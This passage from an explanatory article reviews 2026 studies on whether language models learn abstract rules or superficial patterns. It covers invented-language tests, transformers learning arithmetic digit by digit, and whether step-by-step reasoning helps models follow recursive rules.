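With examples alone, GPT-5 did worse than the lookup table on both tasks. It predicted labels about as well as the exhaustive search once the prompt described the kind of machine involved. It still had to work out the particular machine from the examples, so it had apparently lacked knowledge of what kind of rule to look for, rather than the ability to infer one. The same information helped much less with completing strings, where GPT-5 never matched the lookup table. Gupta and colleagues tested it on only 30 languages, but the gaps are too large to be noise.

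A lookup table can beat a more capable model here because five symbols are usually enough to predict the answer in such a small language. This doesn't show that the table has learned the rules. In general, the table can't learn them because it has no access to the machine's hidden state.

### Languages that nobody speaks

The strongest evidence against calling language models "stochastic parrots" comes from rules that go against the patterns of ordinary text. In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues reported tests in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* in which the prompt described an invented language but gave no examples of correct output. They ran each task 50 times on each of five configurations: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and a Qwen model with step-by-step reasoning on or off.

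One task used letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt listed these pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English, they made up about 0.2 percent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story. When the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57 percent. Copying from the prompt cannot explain this difference, because both prompts contained the pairs.

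In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each verb and mark it with the ending -qw. When they were also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, they chose less similar verbs. They were therefore responding to a described relation between meanings, not just reproducing words that often occur together.

In the hardest tasks, models translated between two invented systems. In one task, the first system marked past, present and future with the endings -qw, -jx and -kz, and the second marked them with -jx, -kz and -qw. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. This task had about 15 such requirements, and the models' answers were much closer to the correct translation than random strings were, with some matching it exactly.

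Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that these models can do more than repeat superficial patterns, which is a narrower claim than their title suggests. They say that nearly everything counts as pattern matching if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract. Using the new endings correctly probably goes beyond pattern matching in Chang and colleagues' stricter sense, although the training data surely contains many examples of replacing symbols according to a list. Like RELIC, these tests state the rules in the prompt, so they do not show what a model has learned from training.

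### Learning the easiest correlations first

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Shattered Compositionality*. They trained small transformers, with about 10 million parameters, to add four numbers below 1,000. People start with the units and carry to the left, but the transformers learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units last, even when the answers in the training data were written backwards to make carrying easier.

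Correlations in the data explain this order. A number with a large hundreds digit tends to make the sum larger, so its hundreds digit helps to predict the thousands digit of the answer. The last digit of one number does not by itself help to predict the last digit of the sum, because the other three numbers are random. That number's last digit becomes useful once the model knows how much carries into the next column. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the thousands digit of each answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then failed to learn the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

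On other tasks, the models learned several skills at once, and these could interfere with one another. When sorting numbers, the models sometimes mixed up parts of their inputs. For example, a model might write 4667 and 4681 when given 4661 and 4687. These errors became more common when the test numbers differed from the training numbers in certain controlled ways.

Zhao and colleagues report similar brittleness in modern language models when they add clauses to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They say the brittleness persists in larger models and when models write out their working. Zhong, a co-author, concluded in a February 2026 blog post that transformers do not learn rules unless they are trained on carefully designed reasoning data.

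The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Zhong also reports that the errors on familiar problems eventually fell to about zero, and a network may learn a correct method even if it learns the digits in an unusual order. The random hierarchy model shows that learning from correlations doesn't rule out learning rules. The sorting errors are better evidence, because a model that had learned to sort would never output a number that wasn't in the list. For large models, a drop in accuracy on altered problems could have many causes, and it doesn't reveal the order in which the model learned its skills.

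### Does step-by-step reasoning supply the rules?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token. Petty and colleagues cite proofs that a single pass through these layers belongs to a class of computations that most computer scientists believe is too weak to check strings against every context-free grammar. A transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can do these checks in principle. On one view, step-by-step reasoning therefore lets a model follow rules that it can't follow in a single pass.

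In several experiments, models did better when they worked through intermediate steps. Pruthi and colleagues' small transformers handled new combinations of operations only when they wrote out each intermediate result. In the tests of invented languages, the hardest translation task used none of the symbols in the prompt. On that task, Qwen's typical answer with reasoning switched on had a similarity of 0.65 to the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The next best figure was GPT-4o's 0.06, and Qwen without reasoning scored no higher than that.

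A more sceptical view is that reasoning only breaks a problem into pieces that are already familiar. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tested this on small models with nested plans of 48 subgoals, in which the model had to match the end of each subgoal with its beginning. Every plan was 194 tokens long, whatever its depth, so length could not cause the errors. The depth a model could handle in a single call depended on the depth of its training plans and not on its number of layers, from 2 to 12. When the researchers split deeper plans into several calls, each within the depths seen in training, the models succeeded again.

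This result fits both views. The whole procedure solved plans that a single call could not, but no single call went beyond the model's training. People also evaluate a deeply nested expression by simplifying the innermost brackets and repeating. Similarly, if a model picks the right piece each time and stops at the right point, it is applying a recursive rule, even if every step resembles its training examples.

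However, performance depends on who divides up the problem. In the study of nested logic, results at greater depths improved, but remained imperfect, when the models solved a formula piece by piece, following its parse tree. The formula had already been parsed for them, so the procedure, not the model, supplied part of the rule. In RELIC, the models had to organise the work themselves, and they often chose a valid method and then abandoned it.

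A model can also take more steps without writing them out. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly before it answers. After training on true-or-false expressions nested up to eight deep, it was still more than 90 percent accurate at depth 14, and its accuracy rose as it took more internal steps. Reusing one set of weights, as recurrent networks do, makes it easier to apply the same rule at every depth.

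None of these results sets a limit for current models. The newest model tested here, GPT-5.1, is already several versions old, and small gains in reliability can make a large difference on long problems. The deep expression that Schulz and colleagues show in their paper takes about 126 operations. A model that gets each operation right 99 percent of the time would solve it 28 percent of the time, while one that gets each right 99.9 percent of the time would solve it 88 percent of the time.
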